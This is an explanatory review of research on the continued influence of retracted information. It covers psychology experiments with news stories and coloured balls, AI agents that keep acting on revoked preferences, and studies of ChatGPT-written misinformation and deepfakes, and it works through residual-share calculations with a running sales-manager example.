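# Do people and AI agents keep acting on AI outputs after they are retracted?

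## What counts as retracting an AI output, and how is lingering reliance measured?

A retraction is a notice that an earlier output was wrong or that people should stop using it. An AI output may be a figure, a summary, a piece of advice or a plan, and a person or another AI system may already have used it by the time the notice arrives. Psychologists have studied the same situation with false news reports since the late 1980s. They often find that a retracted claim continues to shape people's memory and reasoning, which they call the continued influence effect. Lingering reliance is a broader term for any use of an output in belief, reasoning or action, by a person or an AI system, that continues after the retraction arrives.

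Few experiments have an AI system withdraw its own advice. Most methods for measuring lingering reliance come from related studies, such as those using fictional news stories, coloured balls in a box or AI agents whose instructions change. These methods apply to AI retractions by analogy.

Suppose a sales manager asks an AI assistant what share of customers renewed their contracts last year. The assistant answers 84 percent, and she puts the figure in a quarterly report. A second AI system, which drafts the company's budget, reads the report and plans for two new hires. The next morning the assistant posts a message withdrawing the figure. The assistant is the upstream agent, the system that produces an output, and the budget system is the downstream agent, which takes that output as input. The renewal rate is a premise of the hiring plan, meaning a fact or permission that a conclusion or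 planned action depends on.

### Retraction, correction, warning and deletion

The assistant's message is a bare retraction because it doesn't replace the 84 percent with another number. A correction also gives the right answer or explains the error. The message would have been a correction if the assistant had added that the true rate was 48 percent, or that it had counted cancelled contracts as renewals. A self-correction comes from the same system that made the error. Debunking is a correction that addresses a specific false claim after people have encountered it, and it usually comes from someone else, such as a fact-checker.

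A warning comes before the content. It may be a line above an answer saying that its figures could be false, or an inoculation, which explains how a source or technique can mislead. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a misleading article attributed to ChatGPT, followed by the chatbot's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes. This disclaimer is neither a warning nor a retraction, because it comes after the content but doesn't withdraw any specific claim.

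*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses a grading prompt to assess how a language model retracts its own statements. A retraction counts only if its wording identifies exactly which part of the claim is withdrawn, so "the above claim" is not specific enough. Whether the original claim was correct doesn't affect the grade, which is sensible because withdrawing a claim is different from asserting its opposite. *Retractions* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2025) includes this distinction in its formal definition, under which a retraction informs people that an earlier observation was noise. For example, if an assistant made up a figure of 84 percent, the figure has no support but could still be right by luck.

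Deletion removes the content but doesn't necessarily notify anyone. If the assistant's maker erased the answer from the chat, the report and the hiring plan would not change. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI agents in *Forgetting Without Restarting*: an agent's summaries and pending plans remain after someone deletes the memory record behind them. Tracing the 84 percent figure from chat to report to plan requires provenance, a record of which sources and earlier outputs an item came from. An agent can also hold a stale memory, a stored item that was valid when saved but has since become outdated or been withdrawn, such as last month's price list.

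### Belief, inference, action and trust

After the retraction notice, the manager may still believe that 84 percent of customers renewed. She may drop the figure but still tell the board that customers seem loyal, which she inferred from it the day she got it. The advertisements for the two new jobs may stay up. Her trust in the assistant may fall or stay the same. Researchers are better off measuring these four outcomes (belief, inference, action and trust) separately, because one can change without the others.

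The news-report experiments mostly measure whether people use a retracted claim in their inferences. In the usual task, which Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) describe in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*, participants read 10 to 15 statements about an unfolding event and then answer open questions about it. People who remember that a later statement corrected the cause of a fire may still use the original cause in their answers. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) scored open answers 1 for a clear reference to the retracted claim, 0.5 for a doubtful one, and 0 for an answer that omitted or discredited it. A participant who writes "someone alleged an affair, but that was withdrawn" scores 0, although they still remember the claim.

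Trust in AI should be measured separately from reliance on a retracted claim. Spearing and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with seven statements about the economics in the article, and used eight separate items to measure trust in AI-generated content. Their inoculation lowered trust without significantly lowering reliance on the article, so a drop in trust is poor evidence that people have stopped relying on a particular claim. Actions can also differ from the other measures, since an AI agent may act on a withdrawn preference without mentioning it.

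When the downstream agent writes text, researchers must score the text itself because they have no belief to ask about. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, records whether an article contains the complete false claim, whether it endorses the claim and whether it explicitly rejects it. A budget memo containing the sentence "one estimate puts renewals at 84 percent" neither endorses nor rejects the figure, but it still passes the figure to the next system that processes the memo.

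### The three-group design

The standard experiment compares three groups that read about an event and then answer the same questions. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) describes a version in which participants read about a warehouse fire. One group reads that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and later reads that they did not. A second group reads the same cause but no retraction. A control group never sees the false content, so its answers serve as a baseline for no influence.

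Write C for the control group's average score, M for the score of the group that saw the claim with no retraction, and R for the score of the group that saw both claim and retraction. The difference M − C is the influence of the claim when nobody withdraws it, and R − C is the influence left over after the retraction. Dividing one by the other gives the residual share:

residual share = (R − C) / (M − C)

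A value of 0 means that the retraction removed all of the claim's influence, and a value of 1 means that it removed none.

In an invented example, three groups of 100 managers decide whether to approve the two new hires. In the group that never saw the 84 percent, 20 approve, compared with 70 in the group that saw it without a retraction and 35 in the group that saw it and then its retraction. The residual share is (35 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 15/50, or 0.30.

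Without the control group, comparing 35 approvals with 70 suggests that the retraction left half of the claim's influence in place, even though about 20 of those 35 approvals would have happened anyway. Without the unretracted group, there are 15 extra approvals but no measure of the claim's original effect. If M was 70, the retraction removed most of that effect. If M was 36, the residual share is 15/16, about 0.94, and the retraction removed almost none of it. Even a perfect match between R and C is ambiguous without M, because the claim may never have persuaded anyone.

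Mickelberg and colleagues gave participants 27 statements about a man called John and showed every group two retractions, so the groups did not differ in whether they had seen one. In the experiment where John had supposedly kicked his dog, the residual share calculated from their figures was about 0.20 for how likable people found him and about 0.12 for the inference questions. The share therefore depends on the outcome measured, and a study that reports only one outcome does not establish the share for others. In their other two experiments, the retracted and control groups did not differ reliably. However, with about 100 people in each group, a further test could not rule out a small residue, so these results do not show that the residue was zero.

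The ratio is unreliable when M and C are close together, because a small random error in either can change it greatly. It is negative when R is below C, which means that people have over-corrected. The ratio also suits a bare retraction better than a correction, because a correction adds information that the control group never received. For example, the debunking used by Spearing and colleagues included criticisms of trickle-down economics, the theory that the article promoted, but their control group read none of these criticisms. If debunked readers score the same as the control group, the article may still influence them, with the criticisms offsetting its effect. A control group that reads only the criticisms would help to separate the two effects.

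Some researchers use each person's earlier answer as the baseline instead of a separate control group. In *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025) asked participants before an accusation, after it, and after its correction how likely it was that a politician had taken a bribe. This design needs fewer participants, but repeated questions may draw attention to the latest message. Mickelberg and colleagues suspected that repeated ratings had hidden lingering reliance in their own earlier work.

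### When continued reliance is reasonable

A positive residual share does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because the manager may have other grounds for the 84 percent or good reason to doubt the retraction.

An experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues makes it possible to calculate how much belief should remain after a retraction when other evidence still supports it. A box holds one "truth ball", which is yellow or blue with equal probability, and four "noise balls", two of each colour. Participants see the colours of balls drawn with replacement and estimate the probability that the truth ball is yellow. In a retraction, they learn that an earlier draw was a noise ball. A yellow draw has probability 3/5 if the truth ball is yellow and 2/5 if it is blue, so each one multiplies the odds on yellow by 1.5. Two yellow draws raise the odds from 1:1 to 2.25:1, a probability of 69 percent.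 If one is retracted, the other still counts, and the correct odds are 1.5:1, or 60 percent. Someone who had never seen the retracted draw should give the same estimate, so an answer of 60 percent does not show lingering reliance on it.

This holds only if the experimenters choose at random which draw to check. Suppose they instead choose at random among the noise draws and announce only those. The same calculation for two yellow draws, one of them retracted, then gives odds of 2:1, or 67 percent, so belief should hardly move from 69 percent. The reason is that a draw the experimenters passed over is slightly more likely to have been the truth ball. Retractions outside the laboratory often work like this, since people tend to announce the errors they find but not the answers that pass.

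A doubtful retraction may not justify going all the way back to the starting belief. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the question is whether renewals rose. The assistant, which is right about such questions 9 times in 10, says yes, and a colleague who is right 3 times in 4 disputes it. If the odds start out even, the assistant's answer raises them to 9:1 and the colleague's objection divides them by 3. That leaves 3:1, or 75 percent, well above the initial 50 percent. If the colleague were as reliable as the assistant, the objection would return the odds to even.

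The arithmetic treats the two judgments as independent, but Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019) argue in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* that they seldom are, because whoever retracts a claim usually knows about it. In their model, which includes this dependence, belief stays above its starting level after the retraction, and the reliability of the sources drops instead. The dependence matters for self-correction, where the claim and retraction come from the same system and admitting an error gives some reason to doubt the retraction too. People seem to respond to the credibility of both the original source and the retractor. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) found more continued influence with a credible original source and less with a credible retractor, provided that readers knew the credibility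 in time. But in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, a fuller account of the 2019 work, Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020) report that very few individuals made the full update the model prescribes.

A fair test compares what someone believes after a retraction with what they should conclude from the remaining evidence and the retraction, weighted by the retraction's credibility. Only reliance beyond what this justifies needs a psychological explanation. Sanna and colleagues come close to running this test for each participant. They asked participants how likely a reliable or an unreliable prosecutor would be to report a bribe that had or had not happened, then calculated what each participant should conclude from their own assumptions.

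A billing export that also shows 84 percent would give the manager independent support for that figure, but her own quarterly report would not, and neither would any number of memos that other systems had written from it.

### The same comparison for AI agents

An experimenter can create a control for an AI agent by rerunning the same session without the withdrawn item. Studies of people have to use different people as the control group, or the same people at an earlier time.

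| Condition | People | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| C | Never saw the claim | Session rerun without the item in the input |
| M | Saw the claim, no retraction | Session with the item and no notice |
| R | Saw the claim and its retraction | Session with the item, then a notice or a deletion |

Yao and colleagues use the rerun as their standard, so an agent asked to forget something should behave like a copy that never observed it. In one of their tests, the agent chose between two nearly equivalent providers after a preference that excluded one of them had been revoked. In the rerun, the agent avoided that provider 32 percent of the time, not the 50 percent one might assume. It avoided the provider 100 percent of the time with the preference left in place, and 80 percent after the experimenters deleted the original passage but kept the notes derived from it. The residual share is (0.80 − 0.32)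 / (1.00 − 0.32), or about 0.71. The experimenters withdrew things like user preferences and tool results, not another AI's answers, so the study applies to the budget system by close analogy.

Reruns introduce errors of their own, partly because a model may answer an identical request differently the second time. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), requests reissued with the same settings matched the stored answer in 107 of 115 cases, so an experimenter should also rerun the unchanged session and discount differences of that size. An agent with a searchable memory may also retrieve different entries on each run. *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use* (2026) identifies this drift as the main confounder in free reruns and removes it by fixing which entries the system retrieves. *ReplayLens* (2026) likewise keeps the starting state and the memory-writing procedure constant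 while it rebuilds an agent's memory and repeats the question.

A control that leaves the item out entirely may also be inadequate for a language model, if seeing a word makes the model more likely to repeat it. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) told models that a meeting was on Thursday, then corrected the day to Monday. In the control version, a dinner was on Thursday. "Thursday" appeared equally often in both versions, but it was part of the overridden claim only in the main version.

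An experimenter cannot rerun everything either. Yao and colleagues' guarantee excludes actions with effects outside the system, such as sending an email. Their replay also leaves later human messages unchanged, although a manager who had never seen the 84 percent figure might have asked the budget system for something else.

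## Why do people keep using information they know was retracted?

Many people who keep reasoning as if a retracted claim were true can still repeat the retraction when asked. Psychologists and economists have looked for the reason using police messages, news articles and coloured balls rather than withdrawn AI answers, so their findings apply to the sales manager and her 84 percent only by analogy.

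### The warehouse fire

The best-known demonstration is an experiment published in 1994 by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, psychologists at the University of Michigan. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) describe the procedure and repeat it with French speakers.

American psychology students read 15 short messages about a warehouse fire at their own pace, as they would read a newspaper. They learned that the fire might have started with a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. One group read in the sixth message about reports that oil paint cans and pressurized gas cylinders had been in the closet, and in the thirteenth that a police investigator had stated the closet was empty before the fire. The control group read in the sixth message that the closet was empty, and in the thirteenth that two firefighters had left hospital.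 The other 13 messages were the same for everyone.

The students then answered open questions about facts in the messages and about what had probably happened. Both groups recalled the facts about equally well. But the students who had read about the paint and gas kept using them in their explanations, for example to say why the fire was so fierce or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The groups differed in how much they relied on the false claim by 1.52 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average student who had read the claim relied on it more than about 94 percent of the control group did.

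No group read about the paint and gas without a retraction, so the experiment doesn't give a residual share.

Laurent and colleagues ran their version online with 44 people. They replaced the open questions with six multiple-choice ones, and participants divided ten points among four answers by plausibility. One answer to each question fitted the false claim about paint and gas. The 21 people who had read that claim again gave this answer more points than the 23 controls did. A sample this small can reliably detect only large differences (about 0.87 standard deviations by the standard calculation, not the 0.397 given in the paper), so the replication is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

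Two earlier online experiments with the same story had a different result. Connor Desai and Reimers found that the control group mentioned the paint and gas as often as the group that read the retraction. However, the control group, which was never supposed to encounter that idea, had read that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" was empty. The retraction may have worked completely, or this wording may have given the control group the same idea.

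### The rival explanations

Johnson and Seifert's *Memory and Discredited Information* describes an older view that lingering reliance is an editing problem. On this view, a reader has already drawn conclusions from the claim and stored them separately by the time the retraction arrives, and would have to find and change each one to undo the claim's influence. The manager who decided on Monday that her customers were loyal may not think of that judgment when she deletes the 84 percent on Tuesday.

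According to the model-updating account, people keep using retracted information because they don't fully revise their situation model while reading the retraction. A situation model is a reader's overall picture of an event, including the reported facts and the causes, inferences and feelings the reader has added. In the warehouse story, the paint and gas explain the explosions. Without them the explosions have no cause, and the reader may prefer a complete story that is wrong to a correct one that is incomplete.

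Several results suggest that people are more likely to keep using a retracted claim if it explains why something happened. In a separate conference paper, Johnson and Seifert found that people based inferences on a discredited item when it had helped explain the events in a story, but not when the same content came up only in passing. Hamby, Ecker and Brinberg (2020), in *How Stories in Memory Perpetuate the Continued Influence of False Information*, tested the idea with a story about a sick man whose medicine doesn't work. As Willmot (2019) describes the study in *Why we continue to believe false information even after we've learned it's not true*, everyone read that the man took the medicine with lemonade and that citrus drinks stop it from working, and later that the claim about citrus was untrue. Some participants had also read that he took it at the wrong time of day. A day later, the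 people without that other explanation were more likely to blame the lemonade, even though most of them remembered the retraction. Retractions that supply an alternative cause tend to work better for the same reason, though the retracted claim often still has some influence.

According to the retrieval-failure account, the error happens later, when the person answers a question or makes a decision. Both the claim and its retraction are stored in memory. A question about the fire brings the paint and gas to mind automatically, but recalling that the police withdrew that claim takes deliberate effort. If that effort fails, the person remembers the claim without remembering that it is false. Someone might therefore reason from the claim at one point, yet correctly report the retraction when asked about it directly.

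A third possibility is that the reader understood and remembers the retraction but doesn't believe it. O'Rear and Radvansky argued in 2020 that this disbelief contributes to the continued influence effect. A student may suspect that the police investigator is mistaken or that the warehouse owner has something to hide, and the doubt may even be reasonable.

More than one of these explanations can be true. One reader may reject a retraction, while another accepts it and later fails to recall it. Experiments can help separate the explanations by varying when people receive information. Information given before the retraction should affect a failure that happens during reading, while information given at any time before the test should affect a failure of recall.

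### Measuring the reader's picture of the event

Hey and colleagues used this difference in timing. They also measured situation models, which earlier researchers had only inferred from people's final answers. Their 435 participants read a news report about a waterworks that shut down after dead fish appeared in a river. In the third of eight paragraphs, a named man blamed a pharmaceutical company for illegally dumping chemicals. In the sixth, another man said there was no evidence against the company and that its factory met all standards.

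After each of these two statements, participants answered nine questions, such as how risky the water would be to drink and what legal consequences might follow. They could answer without mentioning the company, so their answers showed how much the accusation shaped their understanding of the situation. Raters who didn't know the hypotheses scored how strongly the written answers agreed or disagreed with the accusation. The participants then spent 45 minutes on arithmetic, reasoning tasks and pages of *The Great Gatsby*. Finally, they rated six statements, including one that the company should take responsibility for the incident.

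The retraction reduced agreement with the accusation on all nine questions, so readers did revise their mental models, but to different degrees. People whose answers still contained more of the accusation just after the retraction also tended to agree with it more 45 minutes later. The correlation was 0.57, so one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other.

The timing test varied when participants learned how credible the accuser and the retractor were. Each man was either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger who had spread misleading information. Half the participants learned this before reading each man's statement, and the other half only after reading the statement and answering the nine questions. Both halves had the information well before the final test, so both should have used it if lingering reliance came purely from what people retrieve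 at the end. Only the first half did. In that half, the accuser's credibility raised final agreement by 0.35 on a standardized scale, and the retractor's credibility lowered it by 0.32. In the other half, neither made a measurable difference.

That is good evidence against a pure retrieval account, but people in the second half may have forgotten which man was the blogger, which would have left them nothing to retrieve. Their ratings of the two men's credibility at the end don't rule this out, because the screen showed the descriptions again. Hey and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely.

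Other parts of their data fit the model-updating account less well. Among people who knew the credibility in advance, the model measured before the retraction predicted the final answers about as well as the one measured after it (standardized effects of 0.30 and 0.35). If the retraction had replaced one model with another, the older one should have had no separate effect. Hey and colleagues suggest that readers kept both versions in memory and drew on both at the test. The retractor's credibility also had an effect on the final answers that the measured model didn't explain. Participants may have separately remembered that the retraction came from someone they didn't trust, which is close to the idea that people sometimes refuse a retraction.

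The experimenters manipulated credibility but only measured the situation models, so the claim that the models caused the final answers rests partly on correlation. The two sets of questions also overlap, since both concern the same company and river. Every participant in the main experiment read both the accusation and the retraction. Without a control group, the scores show who agreed with the accusation more, but not how much of that agreement remained from reading it.

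### Watching people read a retraction

Readers might also fail to update because they skim the retraction. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* by tracking the eye movements of 74 students as they each read 12 pairs of short news passages. The first passage gave the cause of an event, such as arson for a bushfire. The second did not correct this, gave a different cause (lightning), or gave the different cause and a reminder that earlier reports had blamed arson. Both kinds of retraction count as corrections because they supplied the right cause.

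The students spent longer on the second passage when it contained a correction, even after the researchers allowed for its extra length, so they were not skimming the corrections. The corrections reduced but did not eliminate agreement with statements that fitted the old cause, such as that the government should spend more on preventing arson. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.70 without a correction, 0.55 with a correction and 0.49 with a correction and a reminder. These figures don't measure how much the students still relied on the arson claim, because no group read about the fire without it, and many people might want more spending on arson prevention anyway.

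The reminder made students more likely to mention the original cause when asked what had started the fire (65% of the time, up from 53%), but made them rely on it less. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people rely on a false claim simply because it is familiar. It fits the view that seeing the old and new causes side by side helps readers connect them. But the retrieval account can also explain it, because students who saw the reminder mentioned the change of cause more often (53% of the time, compared with 32%).

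Better readers showed a larger drop in agreement after a correction, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in revising one's understanding of a text. Working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate several items at once, did not predict reliance on the old cause. That result is only weak evidence against the updating account, because the working-memory tests had estimated reliabilities of 0.31 and 0.35 in this sample, where 1 would mean no measurement error. The link between eye movements and later reliance was also tentative. Longer reading went with less reliance only when the correction came without a reminder.

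### Retractions without a story

When an experiment uses a story about a fire, people may keep using retracted information because they want a cause for the fire, misremember the facts or distrust the police. Gonçalves and colleagues removed all three factors by using a box with one truth ball and four noise balls, two yellow and two blue. In each round, participants first see two draws. They then either see another draw or learn whether a randomly chosen earlier draw was the truth ball or a noise ball. They report their belief about the truth ball's colour after each new piece of information.

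The design allows an exact comparison between a retraction and ordinary new evidence. Suppose the first two draws are both blue. Each multiplies the odds on blue by 3/2, so the odds are now 9:4, a probability of 69 percent.

Now suppose that the third draw is yellow. It counts just as strongly the other way and multiplies the odds on blue by 2/3:

9/4 × 2/3 = 3/2, or 60 percent

Suppose instead that the participant learns that one of the two blue draws was a noise ball. If the truth ball is blue, that draw could have been any of three blue balls, two of which are noise, so the probability that it was noise is 2/3. If the truth ball is yellow, every blue ball in the box is noise, so the probability is 1. The ratio of the two is again 2/3:

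9/4 × (2/3 ÷ 1) = 3/2, or 60 percent

The retraction and the new yellow draw carry the same amount of information, and each should lower belief from 69 to 60 percent. So a participant who reacts less to the retraction than to the draw is treating it differently because it is a retraction.

In the standard version, 366 people (211 in 2020 and 155 in 2024) played 32 rounds each, and more accurate reports improved their chance of a higher payment. On average, a new draw moved their reported belief by 7.4 percentage points, and an equivalent retraction moved it by 3.7 points less, or about half as much. The shortfall was about 55 percent in log-odds, the scale on which each draw should have the same effect. If one of two blue draws were retracted, a shortfall of that size would leave a participant at about 65 percent instead of 60. Compared with beliefs in rounds where the retracted draw had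 never appeared, the figures imply a residual share of about 0.54.

Participants could not have forgotten the evidence, because all the draws stayed on the screen. They had no reason to doubt the retraction, no political stake in the balls' colours, and no story that the retraction would leave with a gap. Having committed themselves by stating a belief doesn't explain the result either, because retractions fell short by just as much in a variant where participants reported their beliefs only at the end of each round.

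General biases can't explain the result either. Many people are too cautious with probabilities, and might report 60 percent when they should report 69. But such a person should give the same cautious answer after the yellow draw, because the correct answer is the same in both cases.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes, does not explain how participants responded to retractions. They showed this bias with new draws but the reverse with retractions. For example, if a participant sees two blue draws and a yellow one, then learns that the yellow one was noise, the retraction supports their belief in blue. Confirmation bias would lead them to give it extra weight, but retractions of this kind fell furthest short of the effect that an equivalent new draw had on beliefs.

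Gonçalves and colleagues argue that this happens because retractions are harder to process than direct evidence. A blue draw is direct evidence about the truth ball. To use the news that a draw was noise, a person has to combine it with the colour of that draw, then work out what the remaining draws would have implied without it. Similarly, to use the assistant's message properly, the manager has to work out what she would think about renewals if she had never seen the 84 percent figure.

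The participants' behaviour fits this explanation. After a retraction they took almost a tenth longer to answer than after an equivalent draw, made larger errors, and gave answers that varied more from one occasion to the next. They did better when no other draw had come between the retracted draw and its retraction, which let them go back to the belief they had just held. The shortfall was then 35 to 40 percent. The experiment did not test whether a retraction works better after a minute than after a month.

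Explaining further what a retraction meant made little difference. Some participants saw a message saying that a noise ball was uninformative and that they should ignore having seen it, but their beliefs were not significantly closer to the correct ones. This may be because someone can agree to ignore a piece of evidence without knowing what to believe once it is gone.

The evidence that complexity causes the shortfall is less direct than the evidence that the shortfall exists. The researchers registered most of their hypotheses before collecting the first data, but added the formal one about complexity later, after feedback from colleagues. People would also give slow and variable answers if they found retractions unfamiliar or odd. But practice did not reduce the shortfall, which was just as large in the second half of the experiment, by which time nearly everyone had seen a retraction.

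The experiment doesn't refute the explanations based on stories and memory, because it deliberately left out the situations they concern. But even with better memory, a trusted retractor and a replacement cause, some reliance on retracted information might remain. About 70 percent of participants individually kept relying on it to some degree, so the average doesn't come from a confused minority.

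### Impressions of people

Retractions can also work almost completely, most clearly in studies where people form an impression of someone. Mickelberg and colleagues ran three experiments, each retracting a different claim about a man named John: that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, that he kicked his dog, and that he cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree.

The researchers expected people to be more likely to keep relying on the false claim about John if it explained something else about him, so each experiment included a detail that the claim would explain. Depending on the experiment, participants read that he and his wife had seen a marriage therapist, that they had taken the dog to the vet for a head injury, or that he now enjoyed an open view of the river. They then rated how likable he was on a scale from 1 to 7. The residual shares in the table are calculated from the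 reported differences.

| Claim about John | Drop in likability, claim not retracted | Drop in likability, claim retracted | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an affair | 0.74 | 0.15 (not significant) | about 0.2 |
| Kicked his dog | 1.51 | 0.31 | about 0.2 |
| Cut down the tree | 0.69 | −0.08 (not significant) | about −0.1 |

Only the dog experiment produced a statistically reliable effect, but about the same share of the original influence, roughly a fifth, remained after the retraction in the affair experiment. The dog story had done twice as much damage to John's reputation, so the remaining fifth was easier to detect with about 100 people in each group. The tree experiment showed no sign of remaining influence. When Mickelberg and colleagues pooled the three experiments, the average effect on likability was small and the margin of error included zero.

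It isn't clear why impressions of John recover so well. A list of unrelated acts may not form a connected story, so removing one item may leave no gap. But the matching details were meant to connect the acts, and they had no reliable effect in two of three experiments. Earlier studies suggest that a retracted claim may keep its influence when it matches what people already believe about a group. People still thought worse of a politician after the correction of a false report about donations from a criminal, but only if the politician belonged to the party they opposed. A retracted diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression also continued to affect how people judged a patient. John, by contrast, wasn't identified with any particular group. *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, by Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, also found lingering effects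 with fictional politicians, whom participants met through mock social media posts.

People may also rely less on a retracted claim when the story ends badly. In another version of the medicine story, Hamby and colleagues varied whether the patient recovered. The retracted claim about citrus drinks had less influence on people who read that he did not recover. The researchers suggest that people try harder to be accurate about the causes of bad outcomes because they may want to avoid such outcomes in future.

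### A retracted claim and a real choice

Nearly all of these experiments measure what people say or write, and someone could write on a questionnaire that a gas cylinder was to blame without acting on that belief. Hamby and colleagues included a choice with a small real consequence. Participants read a poker player's account of a match in which he takes a long drink of kombucha, a fermented tea, feels his mind clear and folds his hand. One group read that kombucha improves mental performance, which would help explain his success, and another read that it improves muscle function, which would not. Both groups later learned that the claim they had read was untrue.

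At the end, the researchers offered participants a choice of drinks. Willmot reports that those who had read the claim about mental performance were more likely to pick the kombucha. They were also more likely to remember the claim as true and to credit the drink for the player's win.

The result extends lingering reliance from answers to actions. It again points to the causal role of the claim, since both groups had read a false claim about the same drink and then its retraction. The comparison doesn't give a residual share, however, because some people would have chosen kombucha without reading anything about it. People who have just finished a psychology experiment may also find a promise of a clearer mind more attractive than a promise of better muscles, whether or not it explains a poker game. Separating these possibilities would require knowing how often each group chose kombucha when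 nobody retracted the claim. Little was also at stake in the choice, and a manager who has to defend two new hires to her board has more reason to check the basis for her decision than someone picking a free drink.

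## Does AI-generated content still influence people after it is debunked or flagged as fake?

The warehouse fire and box-of-balls experiments used claims that researchers had written themselves. Newer experiments use AI-generated articles and videos, which makes them closer to the sales manager's case but still only analogous to it. The experimenters, not the AI system that made the content, issued the notices, sometimes presenting them as coming from a platform or a fact-checker. Many of the notices were also warnings rather than retractions.

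### A misleading article from ChatGPT

Spearing and colleagues ran the fullest test, which consisted of two experiments with 1,223 American adults in total. For the first, they had ChatGPT write a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. They chose the topic because people in a pilot study had heard of the theory but held no firm view on it. Participants read an article, spent a minute on a word puzzle, and then rated how much they agreed with statements about the economy that matched or contradicted ChatGPT's case.

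The first experiment had six groups of about 100 people. The control group read about the retirement of a fictional radio host. Two groups read the misleading article with no notice, one under ChatGPT's name and the other under that of a human author, "Alex Kennedy". The remaining three groups read the ChatGPT version with something added:

- before the article, a passage praising the knowledge and safeguards of AI systems
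- before the article, an inoculation explaining that these systems absorb human biases and sometimes make things up
- after the article, ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes

For the second experiment, ChatGPT produced arguments that included invented experts, statistics and quotations, and the researchers put the seven most persuasive into a new article. They kept the control group and the two bylines. The other three groups read the inoculation before the article, a debunking after it, or both. This time the inoculation specifically warned that AI tools can invent statistics and attach them to fake experts, as the article did. The 77-word debunking said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the usual criticisms of the theory, but it didn't address the seven arguments individually.

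The article swayed readers in both experiments, and the byline made no significant difference. If anything, readers agreed slightly more when the byline was ChatGPT than when it was Alex Kennedy.

The table shows the residual share of the ChatGPT article's influence after each notice. The figures are approximate because they come from the published test statistics. When groups are about the same size, the square roots of these statistics are proportional to the differences between the groups. For the debunking, the residual share is √12.05 / √37.51, or 0.57.

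| Notice | When people read it | Experiment | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's disclaimer | After the article | 1 | 0.90 |
| Inoculation | Before | 1 | 0.89 |
| Inoculation | Before | 2 | 0.70 |
| Debunking | After | 2 | 0.57 |
| Inoculation and debunking | Before and after | 2 | 0.24 |

Debunking reduced reliance on the article by 0.36 standard deviations, a modest effect compared with those in earlier research on corrections, while the disclaimer and the inoculation did not reduce it significantly.

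In the second experiment, inoculation reduced reliance by 0.25 standard deviations, which narrowly missed statistical significance. This doesn't show that debunking works better than inoculation. When Spearing and colleagues compared the two groups directly, they found no significant difference, and the data were about five times as likely if the two notices worked equally well as if they did not.

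Only the group that read both notices gave answers that the researchers could not distinguish from the control group's. They say the influence was eliminated, which slightly overstates the result. The data were only about twice as likely if no influence remained as if some did, and the best estimate is that about a quarter remained. The advantage of reading both notices over reading the debunking alone was also barely significant (p = 0.047). The criticisms in the debunking may also have offset some remaining influence.

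### Why less trust did not mean less reliance

The inoculation lowered trust in AI in both experiments, but it did not reduce reliance on the article. Spearing and colleagues think this was mainly because readers didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. One of the fabricated arguments claimed that a professor's research had shown a 30 percent rise in innovation after tax incentives for start-ups. A reader warned that AI tools invent statistics would still have to work out whether this one was invented. The debunking told readers that the problem was in this article and gave them reasons to doubt its conclusion. This would also explain why the inoculation seemed to help when a debunking followed it.

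Readers may also have thought the inoculation was meant for other people because they were confident they would notice any false claims. Or the arguments may have matched what they already believed.

Another possibility is that an argument can persuade people regardless of who wrote it. Someone who finds it plausible that lower taxes encourage investment has little reason to change their mind on learning that ChatGPT wrote the argument. But they have no reason to believe a claim about an invented professor's research if the source is unreliable. That might be why the inoculation appeared to have a larger effect in the second experiment, although the experiments also differed in other ways and neither effect was significant.

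Conversely, the debunking reduced reliance on the article but, on its own, did not significantly reduce trust in AI. The experiments covered only one economic theory and one country, and participants read a finished article. People who ask a chatbot a question and get a personal answer may react differently.

### Deepfake confessions

A video might be harder to dismiss than an article because viewers feel they have seen the event themselves. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, using deepfakes, videos made or altered with AI to show someone saying or doing something they never did. They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, a fictional local official, John Carter, appears to admit on hidden camera that he took a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer,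 Amelia Palmer, confesses to a lapse involving a burger.

Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had been flagged as a deepfake. Afterwards, everyone rated whether the person was guilty on a scale from −3 (definitely not) through 0 (impossible to say) to 3 (definitely yes).

The second experiment had all three groups needed for a residual share. The control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words, and gave an average guilt rating of −0.29. People who saw the deepfake without a warning averaged 2.14, and those who read the specific warning averaged 0.62:

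residual share = (0.62 + 0.29) / (2.14 + 0.29) = 0.91 / 2.43, or about 0.37

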